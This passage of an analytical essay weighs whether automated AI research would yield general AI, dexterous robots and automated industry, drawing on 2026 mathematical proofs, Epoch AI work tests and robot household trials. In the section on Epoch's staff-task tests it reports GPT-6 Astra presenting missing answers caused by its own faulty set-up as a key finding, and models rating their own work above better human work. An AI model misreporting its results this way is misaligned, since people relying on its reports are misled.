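The economic definition is the hardest to satisfy and matters most for the later premises, because an industry that runs without human labour has no people to correct bad decisions.

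### The argument that AI research contains every other skill

A system that is good only at AI research might still be able to build a system that is good at other things. Every skill that AI has today came from researchers finding a network design, gathering data and choosing a training method. A system that could do all AI research could therefore do the research needed to teach a model contract law or how to find faults in pumps. It would find any method that human researchers would eventually have found, probably sooner. A chess program, by contrast, can be superhuman at chess and still be unable to produce anything except chess moves.

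The argument is valid, but it depends on what "all AI research" covers. Epoch AI has drafted a list of more than sixty tasks in a leading AI company's research workflow, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Suppose a system earned a 5 on every task. To teach a model to draft contracts, the company would still need contracts, and lawyers who could say which drafts were good. If "all AI research" includes getting that information from the world, a system that can do all of it is already close to general, and the argument assumes most of its conclusion. If the phrase covers only the work inside the company, AI may be able to do all of it sooner, but the conclusion no longer follows.

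Recent practice fits the second reading. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, improved at office work through better computer use combined with "targeted training for professional environments". The company apparently had to train for those skills directly, at least in part, rather than rely on better algorithms to produce them.

This slows progress toward general ability but doesn't make it unreachable, because companies can buy contracts and hire lawyers. If a new skill takes two months of research and four months of collecting and grading examples, making the research ten times faster cuts the total from six months to 4.2, a speed-up of about 1.4 times. A company can work on many skills at once, but then it needs many more graders.

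### A loop that leaves broad ability behind

Cunningham and colleagues model this worry with two kinds of capability: narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. Better algorithms may improve both, but only narrow capability feeds back into research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration does not depend on broad capability. AI research could therefore speed up without limit while having little effect on the rest of the economy.

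It is tempting to conclude that broad ability must lag whenever the loop is narrow, but the model does not imply this. Suppose 1 percent better algorithms always bring 0.5 percent more broad ability. If algorithms accelerate, broad ability accelerates too, at half the growth rate. For broad ability to miss the acceleration, this response (the passthrough) has to shrink as algorithms improve. In the paper's terms,

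combined elasticity of the research loop + percentage change in the passthrough per 1 percent better algorithms > 1

is the condition for broad ability to accelerate.

In a loop with a combined elasticity of 1.2, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by about 15 percent each time efficiency doubles. Broad ability keeps accelerating as long as the passthrough falls by less than 13 percent per doubling. If the passthrough starts at 0.5 and falls by a fifth with each doubling, then after ten doublings algorithms are about a thousand times as efficient and improving four times as fast as at first. Broad ability has risen less than fivefold, and its growth rate has fallen by more than half. Broad ability never reaches six times its starting level, however long the loop continues.

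Nobody has measured the passthrough for broad ability. Cunningham and colleagues guess that it is roughly constant for overall capability, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But the index is built from benchmarks, and most benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so the steady trend is weak evidence about work that is hard to grade. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. It might bring solutions to old mathematical puzzles and new materials from computational chemistry, but only slow progress in messier fields.

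### Why automatic checking matters

The passthrough might shrink because of how models learn from their own attempts. Each attempt has to be graded, and a large training run may involve millions of them. If a computer can grade an attempt in one second, grading a million takes twelve days on one machine and a few minutes on several thousand. If a professional needs half an hour per attempt, grading a million takes 500,000 hours, or nearly 280 years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would cost $50 million for one round of training in one field.

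A company can train another model to imitate the professional's verdicts, which makes them cheap again but less reliable. The errors do the most damage on tasks that the model being trained can barely do. If one attempt in 100 is good and the judge is wrong 10 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 attempts it approves nine of the ten good ones and 99 of the 990 bad ones. Eleven of every twelve approved attempts are therefore bad. A program that checks formal proofs approves no invalid proofs. Liu and colleagues warn more generally that unreliable feedback, or a mismatch between the test and the real aim, can steer improvement in the wrong direction.

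Better learning methods could make up for the shortage of graded attempts. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a human apprentice could pick up a job from a few weeks of a manager's corrections, rather than a million graded attempts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover such methods while trying to raise its benchmark scores, including methods that let a model update its weights while people use it. Researchers can easily measure learning speed by giving a model ten examples of an unfamiliar task with a known answer, then testing it. A narrow self-improving system could therefore work on learning faster, which would broaden the range of tasks it can do.

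This is the most promising route from premise 2 to premise 3. It could still fail, because a method tuned to learn quickly from clean, checkable examples may learn poorly from a manager who is vague, inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

### The proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence of what AI can do comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came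 with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

In November, OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation. One solution is a new kind of efficient algorithm for linear programming, a standard method for planning production and transport. GeekRadar reports in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on December 4. In *Humanity’s First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues also point to a formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in the proof-checking language Lean.

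These results show that language models can do more than recombine what people have already worked out. Specialists had failed to solve some of the problems for decades. A proof checker evaluates only the finished proof, so the model had to select by itself which constructions to pursue over a long stretch of work. Training against final answers can evidently give a model considerable judgement about intermediate steps, at least within one field.

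These proofs are much weaker evidence that improvement spreads to other fields, because a narrow loop would have produced them too. Proofs are easier to check than other intellectual work, and finding a faster algorithm for 3-SAT is close to the narrow capability in the two-capability model.

### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tested models on work that was not designed to be graded by computer. Its staff chose tasks they do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the models' output by hand against the criteria they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task in the round published in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent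 and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the benchmarks do not capture whatever causes the 17-point gap between them on office work. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble identifying the main finding. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any plan to replace human graders with models in training.

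*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a failure from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, where a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

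Two features of the test make the models look further from passing than they may be. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If tasks are dropped once AI has mastered them, the test could continue to show no passes while AI took over more of the office's work. The all-or-nothing standard also hides progress. If a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each with 82 percent probability, it meets all 20 only 2 percent of the time. At 97 percent, it would meet them all more than half the time. Real criteria are not independent, and the last few are probably the hardest, but all-or-nothing pass rates can stay near zero for a long time and then climb quickly.

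AI performance on freelance work may already be at the start of such a climb. The Remote Labor Index consists of paid projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the AI's version is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8 percent of projects, compared with 8.3 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.5 percent for the best agent when the benchmark first appeared. The newer models also had better software around them, so the models account for only part of the gain. Still, nobody can score these projects automatically, and a sixfold rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that broad ability is not improving.

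### Easy questions and consistent answers

Industry needs workers who get easy things right every time. Kelly and colleagues built a benchmark to measure whether AI models do this. It has 544 prompts, some with images, in groups of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The starting question for each group had to be simple to explain, easy for an ordinary person and embarrassing for a leading model to miss. At least one of five mid-2026 models also had to have missed it at least once in four tries.

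The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistent success over repeated tries and close variants, these five averaged 85.8 percent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Each of the five answered correctly at least once in every group of variants, so they were able to answer correctly but did not do so consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least.

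Much of the drop among the best models is what chance would produce. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors falling at random, is right four times in a row only 89 percent of the time. This lower rate still matters for automation, because a long job contains many easy steps. An agent can catch its own errors where a test exists, as when code fails to run, but elsewhere they accumulate.

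Because the questions came from a search for failures, the results don't show how common such weaknesses are. They are more informative about how quickly the weaknesses disappear. Several months after models from mid-2026 made the original errors, the best models answered nearly all the questions correctly. The exception is vision, which accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers and improved far less than text when models had more time to reason. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, also found consistent weaknesses, and it established independently of model performance that people find the questions easy. Poor vision matters little in mathematics but a good deal in graphic design, and it could matter even more in controlling robots.

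### Chollet's objection

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, rejects the usual framing of this question. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argued that intelligence is always specialised, so a mind cannot have more or less of it in the abstract. Human and octopus brains, for example, are each suited to the problems their own species faces. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average over all possible problems. He also argued that a mind is limited by its surroundings, since a child who grows up without other people does not develop normal human abilities, and that most of what we call human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in language, tools, books and institutions. On this view, a machine that improved its own "brain" would soon be limited by factors outside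 it.

The theorem supports Chollet's argument less than he claimed. Yudkowsky's *A Reply to François Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017) points out that the world has regularities, unlike a random draw from all possible problems, and that a mind that exploits them can do well across a vast range of tasks. Legg and Hutter's definition explicitly makes the same assumption by giving simple environments more weight. If every environment counted equally, agents would tend to tie, but the extra weight lets some agents score higher than others.

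The point about specialisation has held up better. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics and 164 on the one for software. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Astra overall but higher on software, at 167. However, these differences are modest, and both models are strong at both subjects. Test scores across subjects also correlate closely enough for Epoch to summarise them in one index. Intelligence in today's models seems to consist of a large common factor plus specialities that depend on training.

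Culture may be the weakest part of the objection when it is applied to language models, because they start from a large share of everything people have written down. A company's AI workforce can also build up its own tools, notes and results, much as a civilisation does, and every copy can read them at once. But it lacks the part of culture that nobody wrote down, such as how a particular plant manager decides which alarm to ignore. Chollet's claim about surroundings applies fully here. AI has gone so far in mathematics partly because a mathematician's surroundings can be represented in a computer, whereas in most jobs AI must enter the surroundings before it can learn from them. The objection is therefore still a reason to expect broad ability to come more slowly, but not a sound argument against superhuman narrow ability.

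### Forecasts of general AI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming this happens this century. Cunningham and colleagues note that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

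Forecasters like those in the poll have tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two passed that figure by July. Even Todd, who expected faster progress than most, predicted a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, by the end of the year. Models reached 94 percent by September.

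That record is a good reason to move the 2047 and 2050 dates earlier, as is the fact that the panel answered before most of the year's proofs appeared. It is much less clear how far to move them, because FrontierMath is as easy to check as a task can be, and revenue can grow quickly when AI is useful to people who still do the rest of the job. The poll's milestone is also strict, since the slowest occupation to automate sets the date. AI that did most cognitive work at a competitive cost would satisfy premise 3 even if a few professions were not yet automated, perhaps many years before the poll's milestone. Anyone who thinks the research loop will stay narrow for a while can consistently believe that Clark's date and the panel's are both about right.

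## Whether a general AI could control robots

Premise 4 needs an AI that can move things as well as reason about them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so capable robots would follow soon after general intelligence. Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, argues roughly as follows:

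1. Remote work, taken as a whole, demands real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and learning on the job. Mechanical engineering and animation are two examples.
2. Machines under remote human control have done skilled physical work for decades. Operators have used them to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later to build underwater structures and perform surgery.
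3. The hardware is therefore good enough, and an AI with the skills in the first step would need only machines to operate.

Binder says current systems are not close to general intelligence in this sense, so nobody can test the conclusion directly. The first two steps are easier to test.

The answer depends largely on whether "every remote job" includes flying drones and steering robots from a distance, which some people already do for a living. If it does, an AI that can do every remote job can operate machines by definition, but an AI could do all the work of law firms and engineering offices and still not qualify as general. If only office work counts, Binder has to show that skill at office work carries over to operating machines.

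### What remote control shows

Binder acknowledges that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present. If operators worked as well through a machine as with their own hands, employers would have had good reason to use remote control more widely, for instance to staff night shifts with operators in another time zone.

In April 2026, the robotics start-up Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.7 on an industrial arm for which it had no examples of folding laundry. According to TokenFeed's *One robot every task*, the model folded T-shirts 80 percent of the time, about as often as people who were operating that arm for the first time. These people had hundreds of hours of experience at remote control, according to ForkLog's *Former Google engineers unveil AI for robots with untrained skills*. So even experienced operators failed about one time in five at a task that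 almost anyone can do by hand, though they would presumably have improved with practice on that arm.

Part of the difference comes from the controls, since an operator sees through cameras and usually feels little or nothing. An AI connected directly to the motors would bypass these controls. Remote operation therefore shows the minimum that the hardware can do, and a good enough controller might get more out of it. But human operators have motor skills from a lifetime of handling objects. Their success shows that the hardware is adequate for a controller with those skills, not whether an AI would learn them from office work.

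### Claude and the robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it.

In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 most of the robot dog tasks that two human teams had attempted earlier, one with Claude's help and one without. Claude worked on its own, except that a researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both teams had finished, Claude took an average of 9 minutes 35 seconds over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361 minutes.

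Claude then failed to fetch the ball. Its program could move the robot dog behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using a handheld controller had brought it back after some practice, by watching the ball drift and correcting each push.

Claude was therefore very fast at the part that resembles ordinary software work but poor at the part that needs constant small corrections, which counts against Binder's first step. The evidence is mixed, though. The human teams' programs had also failed to fetch the ball, while a researcher with more robotics experience wrote one that succeeded, so Claude may have lacked engineering experience rather than a separate motor skill. Ilie and colleagues think current models could very likely complete the task with more time and better supporting software. They also say Anthropic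 had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so the progress since 2025 came from general improvement, as Binder would expect.

The experiment did not test the lowest level of control, such as how to move each leg.

### How a robot model works

Most of the leading systems for handling objects use robot foundation models, which learn from a broad range of data before engineers adapt them to particular tasks. A common kind is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A typical system works in four stages:

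1. Cameras and joint sensors report the scene and the robot's posture, and a person or another program supplies an instruction such as "unload the dishwasher".
2. A large pretrained network interprets the images and words and forms a plan, usually by choosing the next small goal, such as opening the door.
3. A smaller action module produces a short sequence of joint movements towards that goal. The robot carries out some or all of the sequence, takes new images and repeats the process.
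4. A fast controller turns the movements into motor commands, keeps the robot balanced and adjusts the force.

Many action modules work like image generators. They start with random numbers and refine them over several passes into a smooth movement that resembles the examples in their training data.

The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes the planner in π0.7 as a Google language model with four billion weights, attached to an action module with 860 million. Both are far smaller than the leading language models. Helix 02, a model from the humanoid maker Figure, has three layers. RoboHorizon's *Figure's Helix 02 Ditches Code for a Brain* (2026) explains that the top layer plans slowly, the middle one sends commands to the whole body 200 times a second, and the bottom one corrects balance 1,000 times a second.

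These layers exist because a robot sometimes has very little time to react. If a glass slips from a gripper and the planner takes half a second to respond, the glass falls more than a metre in that time. Helix 02's middle layer sends a command every five milliseconds, during which the glass falls about a tenth of a millimetre.

A general AI would probably be too slow to control a robot's joints directly, so it would do the planning and leave the movements to smaller models. Companies have begun to do this with ordinary language models. Figure, for example, has connected its robots to OpenAI's models to help with the reasoning parts of a task, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

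Better instructions can make a robot succeed far more often with the same motor skills. In an early test of π0.7 with an air fryer, the robot succeeded 5 percent of the time. A Physical Intelligence researcher quoted in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* said the rate rose to 95 percent after the team spent half an hour refining how it explained the task. A general AI could presumably refine the instructions itself. This is one anecdote from the company, and better instructions wouldn't help a robot whose fingers could not grip the basket. But it suggests that some failures that look like clumsiness come from poor planning.

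### Where the training data comes from

**Remote operation** provides the most direct training data. While a person steers the robot through a task, a computer records the images and the accompanying movements, which the action module has to learn to produce. But each hour of data takes an hour of both an operator's and a robot's time. In one of the more careful studies, the Toyota Research Institute pretrained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations across many tasks. *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* covers blind, randomised comparisons with models trained for a single task, over 1,800 runs on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Rivière and Denain report that, after fine-tuning, the broadly trained model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly every task.

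**Human video** is far more plentiful. Figure collects recordings of everyday activity through a phone app called Index. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that more than 90,000 people contribute each week and add about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate, Index gathers as many hours of recordings in about 50 minutes as Toyota's whole collection contains. However, video does not record joint commands or finger force, and a robot's hand has different proportions from a person's. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that robots learned from human video once their other training was diverse enough. In one test, the robot data showed how to place eggs in cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by colour.

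**Simulation** lets a robot get years of practice in days without damaging any hardware. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, simulated practice and more than 1,000 hours of human motion data produced a balance controller that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Simulation suits walking because engineers can model a rigid foot on a floor fairly accurately. Cloth, flexible cables and fingertip friction are harder to model, and a skill that relies on errors in the simulation will fail on a real robot.

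**A robot's own practice** lets it learn from the mistakes it actually makes, which an expert's demonstrations rarely include. Physical Intelligence used this method in π*0.6 to raise success rates and speed. A million one-minute attempts would take 100 robots about a week of continuous work, so the robot time needed is manageable. The harder part is judging every attempt and resetting the task, for example by putting folded towels back in a heap. Practice therefore works best for tasks that a machine can check and reset.

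In April 2025, Physical Intelligence tested how much several sources of training data contributed to an earlier model, π0.5, by training it without them. Without images and text from the web, its success rate on familiar kinds of object fell only from 83 to 82 percent. Without data from other robots in other homes, it fell to 57 percent. Web data mattered more for unfamiliar objects. Without it, the share of instructions the robot followed fell from 94 to 80 percent.

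General knowledge from the web helped the robot work out what to do, but its physical skill came mostly from examples of movement. If this pattern holds for stronger models, an AI could be excellent at every office job and still need many examples of movement before it could control a robot skillfully.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes

A robot that needed new training for every room would be of little use outside a fixed workplace. In September 2026, Figure tested robots running its latest model, Helix 2.5, in 30 homes around San Francisco where it had collected no data. The robots had to put toys in a basket, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that they completed 56 percent of the trials. A version with the same design and task training but without the Index pretraining completed 9 percent.

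*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (Park, 2026) lists Figure's count for each chore. The total without Index is 8 percent, slightly below the percentage in the company's text.

| Chore | With Index pretraining | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels and put them in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
| Put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
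| Make a bed | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| All trials | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

A robot got no credit for completing part of a chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. The time limits were generous, at one minute for each toy and three minutes for each towel.

The homes and objects were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained a separate version of the model for each chore, using examples from other places. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind and that no single chore made up more than 1.9 percent of the Index data. At the rate Fox reports, even 1.9 percent of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours. The test is good evidence that a practised skill can transfer to a new house, but it does not show that the robot could learn a new chore there.

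Whole-task scores also exaggerate how much the model improved at single actions. If a robot has to collect 14 toys and each is equally likely to go wrong, a 40 percent success rate means it handles each toy correctly about 94 percent of the time. The version without Index handled about 81 percent correctly. Pretraining therefore cut the errors per toy to a third, a large gain but smaller than the eightfold rise in completed rooms. To clear the room 99 times in 100, the robot would have to handle each toy correctly 99.93 percent of the time, which would mean making almost 90 times fewer errors than it does now.

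### Results from other companies

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that one general model matched earlier models that the company had fine-tuned for single tasks, and showed the "first signs" of combining old skills to do new things, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances. Customers still adapt the models to each job. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which announced a service for outside developers in October, says that developers upload their own data and fine-tune a model before running it. Later that month, Dina's *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026) quoted the company as saying that real-world robotic applications "are not easy".

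Rivière and Denain reviewed what robots from many companies could do by February 2026. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables at the front of a computer, and another DeepMind robot had laced shoes in about four times as long as a person takes. Nobody had shown a robot connecting the cables inside a computer case, where there is little room and the robot can see less. Most robots took three to ten times as long as people, and few companies had tested whether a skill worked with new objects or in new places.

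Warehouse robots were much further ahead. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that puts goods on shelves and takes them off, worked at close to human speed on items as different as books and bags of sweets. Amazon kept people out of the arm's working area, and the arm called for human help with the occasional item it could not handle.

| System and task | Result | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Helix 2.5, chores in 30 new homes | 56% of whole tasks | Figure, the maker |
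| π0.7, folding T-shirts with an unfamiliar arm | 80% | Physical Intelligence, the maker |
| Physical Intelligence's model in a set of hard tasks, such as using a key | about 52% on average | The maker, collected by Rivière and Denain |
| Humanoids putting connectors into battery packs | 99% | CATL, the battery company using them |
| Robots picking and unloading goods in warehouses | over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain |

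The two highest percentages come from workplaces that companies can arrange around the robot, and where it repeats one short task. Robots have become dependable in these settings, but the percentages don't measure relative skill, because making a bed takes many more actions than picking up a box.

### Twenty steps in a row

Suppose a job has 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 82 percent of its jobs. If it gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, it finishes 98 percent.

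A video of one long success is weak evidence of reliability. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* describes a four-minute film in which a robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions. It notes that Figure did not say how many attempts this took. A robot that succeeded at 99 percent of actions would complete the sequence in about half its attempts. One that succeeded at 95 percent would need about 23 attempts on average, but a film of its successful attempt would look the same.

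The calculation is too pessimistic for robots that can detect their mistakes and try again. If a robot fails at 1 percent of steps but detects and retries nine out of ten of those failures, it finishes about 98 percent of 20-step jobs, the same as if each step failed a tenth as often. A general AI could help a great deal by watching the work and recognising failures, such as a towel that is still crumpled. Retrying doesn't help when a failure does permanent damage, such as breaking a glass or stripping a screw.

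Small failure rates also determine how many people a robot fleet needs. A robot that performs an operation every ten seconds, with a 99 percent success rate, fails three or four times an hour. If a person takes two minutes to fix each failure, one person can look after about eight robots. At 99.9 percent, the same person can look after about 80. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that, according to its maker, a laundry robot ran by itself 92 percent of the time, which would mean at least one helper for every 12 robots.

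Some of these helpers already work remotely. A customer of Physical Intelligence mentions its "remote intervention team", and Salvador reports that owners of the NEO home robot will be able to book an expert to supervise it remotely. Binder's argument is most convincing here, because an AI that could do every remote job could also replace these helpers, and the robots would stay as reliable as they are now with human help.

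How soon an AI could help a robot that gets stuck depends on the kind of help the robot needs. Sometimes it needs a decision, such as whether to skip a torn package, which a model with good enough vision could make without any motor skill. At other times the AI would have to steer the arm through a movement that the robot's own model has just failed to make, so it would have to control the arm better than a model built for that purpose. If the gripper jams, a person or another robot has to fix it on site.

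### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests long before they could see and move as well as a one-year-old. He argued that natural selection has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so they feel effortless to us although they are very complex. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it seems hard mainly because we are not yet very good at it. If Moravec is right, AI could master office work long before it can do a plumber's job, and Binder's first step overstates how much the two have in common.

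The contrast between AI's ability to reason and its ability to perceive and act in the physical world is sharper now than in 1988. In the autumn of 2026, an AI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, while Figure's robots failed in 60 percent of trials to clear the toys from a room. Vision was also the main weakness of the best models on the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues set.

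The paradox may instead reflect a shortage of recorded movement. People had written trillions of words before anyone trained a language model, but nobody had kept a comparable record of how hands move. If this shortage is the problem, robots should improve steadily as companies collect more data, rather than slowly, as they would if movement were hard because of its complexity. Fox reports that Helix 2.5 got consistently better as Figure added more Index data, which favours the shortage explanation. Figure's *Project Go-Big* also describes a robot that learned from human video alone to walk through cluttered homes on spoken command.

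This evidence comes from a company with a product to sell, and the robots it describes still fail often. A trend that raises a robot's success rate from 9 to 56 percent might not continue to 99.9 percent, because the remaining failures may involve rare situations or information that no video contains.

### Brooks and the missing sense of touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued that companies were trying to teach robots skilled handwork with videos that contain no touch data. He thinks touch is the most important information for this. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, which detect pressure, vibration and the first signs of slipping. People with numb fingertips struggle to pick up and strike a match even though they can see it. Brooks also argued that speech and image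 recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to capture sound and pictures in a useful form, and that they have no comparable tradition of capturing touch.

Binder's article replies that amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable, and that even ordinary robot hands are better than those. This shows that a skilled controller can do a lot of useful work without fingertips, but not quite that the work needs no feeling, because the wearer can sense the pull of the cable through the harness and knows from a lifetime of experience how much objects weigh and how easily they give under pressure.

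Robots have also done delicate tasks without a sense of touch. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence robot that put a key into a lock and turned it. The designer of the challenge called this especially hard "without any force sensing". The robot was about five times slower than a person, and the company did not show it opening other locks. Its success is evidence against the claim that dexterity is impossible without touch, but Brooks would expect a robot that cannot feel the key meet the pins to be this slow.

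Manufacturers can add a sense of touch. According to Fox, the fingertips of Figure's latest robot detect forces as small as three grams, and Amazon built Vulcan with force sensors. But a sensor is only useful once a model has learned what its readings mean. Index comes from people using a phone app, and a phone cannot record how hard they squeeze. Figure's robots can therefore learn what folding a towel looks like from tens of thousands of hours of human video a day, but they can learn what it feels like only from the much smaller amount of data that robots collect themselves.

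Another way around the problem is to redesign the work so that it requires less dexterity. Binder points out that factories require dexterity because people designed their processes for workers with hands. A robot does not need to hold a screwdriver if the screwdriver is part of its arm, and a company can choose connectors that snap together instead of ones that have to be fitted by feel. This argument is strong for new factories making new products but much weaker for repairing existing equipment, including the equipment that a growing automated industry would depend on at first.

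Brooks makes a good case that present methods will not produce a robot with human dexterity, but money and time can reduce the shortage of touch data. If a useful dataset required a million hours of recordings, 10,000 people wearing sensor gloves for eight hours a day could produce it in about two weeks. An AI that could do every remote job could design the gloves, organise the work and train the models. Somebody would still have to manufacture 10,000 pairs of gloves, as well as robot fingers sensitive enough to use what the models had learned.

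## Whether AI could plan and run industrial production

A factory full of dexterous robots would still need a person or an AI system to decide what to make, buy the materials and deal with breakdowns. Engineers automated much of the physical work of mass production decades ago, but people still do most of the planning and nearly all of the repairs.

### Making an electric motor

An ordinary electric motor has a stator, a fixed ring of thin steel sheets with copper wire wound through it, and a rotor that turns inside. The work of a company that makes a million motors a year includes stamping and stacking the sheets, winding the copper, sealing it with resin, pressing the rotor and bearings onto a shaft, closing the housing and testing the finished motor.

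| Stage | Automated today | What AI has begun to do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Simulation of magnetic fields, heat and stress | Write and run the simulations | Set requirements, interpret failed prototypes |
| Choice of process | Cost comparisons | Suggest alternatives | Decide what the plant can do reliably |
| Tooling | Cutting of dies from digital drawings | Write machining programs | Try out and adjust new tools |
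| Purchasing | Reordering when stock runs low | Find suppliers, compare prices, place orders | Vet suppliers, deal with late or faulty deliveries |
| Scheduling | Production plans from orders and stock | Find better scheduling rules, as AlphaEvolve did for data centres | Replan when a machine or supplier fails |
| Assembly | Stamping, winding, pressing | Guide robots through less regular tasks, such as fitting connectors | Handle loose cables and awkward parts |
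| Inspection | Electrical tests, cameras | Learn to recognise new defects | Judge doubtful cases, trace causes |
| Maintenance | Vibration and temperature alarms | Diagnose faults from logs and manuals | Replace worn parts |
| Recovery from faults | Stopping the line safely | Retry a failed grip | Clear jams, repair damage, restart |

People mostly do the irregular work. For example, a blunt stamping tool leaves tiny burrs on the steel sheets. The burrs let current pass between sheets, and the motors run hot. The final test catches the hot motors, but someone has to trace the problem to the worn tool, many steps earlier. An AI system that could read every measurement in the plant might find the cause faster than an engineer, but someone would still have to take out the tool and sharpen it.

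About seven in ten employees in US manufacturing are production workers. The rest are mostly managers, engineers, buyers and office staff. By the bottleneck rule, an AI that did all the office and engineering work but none of the production work would raise output per employee to at most 1.4 times its current level. If robots did all the production work and people still did the other work, the limit would be 3.3 times, and much larger gains would require automating both.

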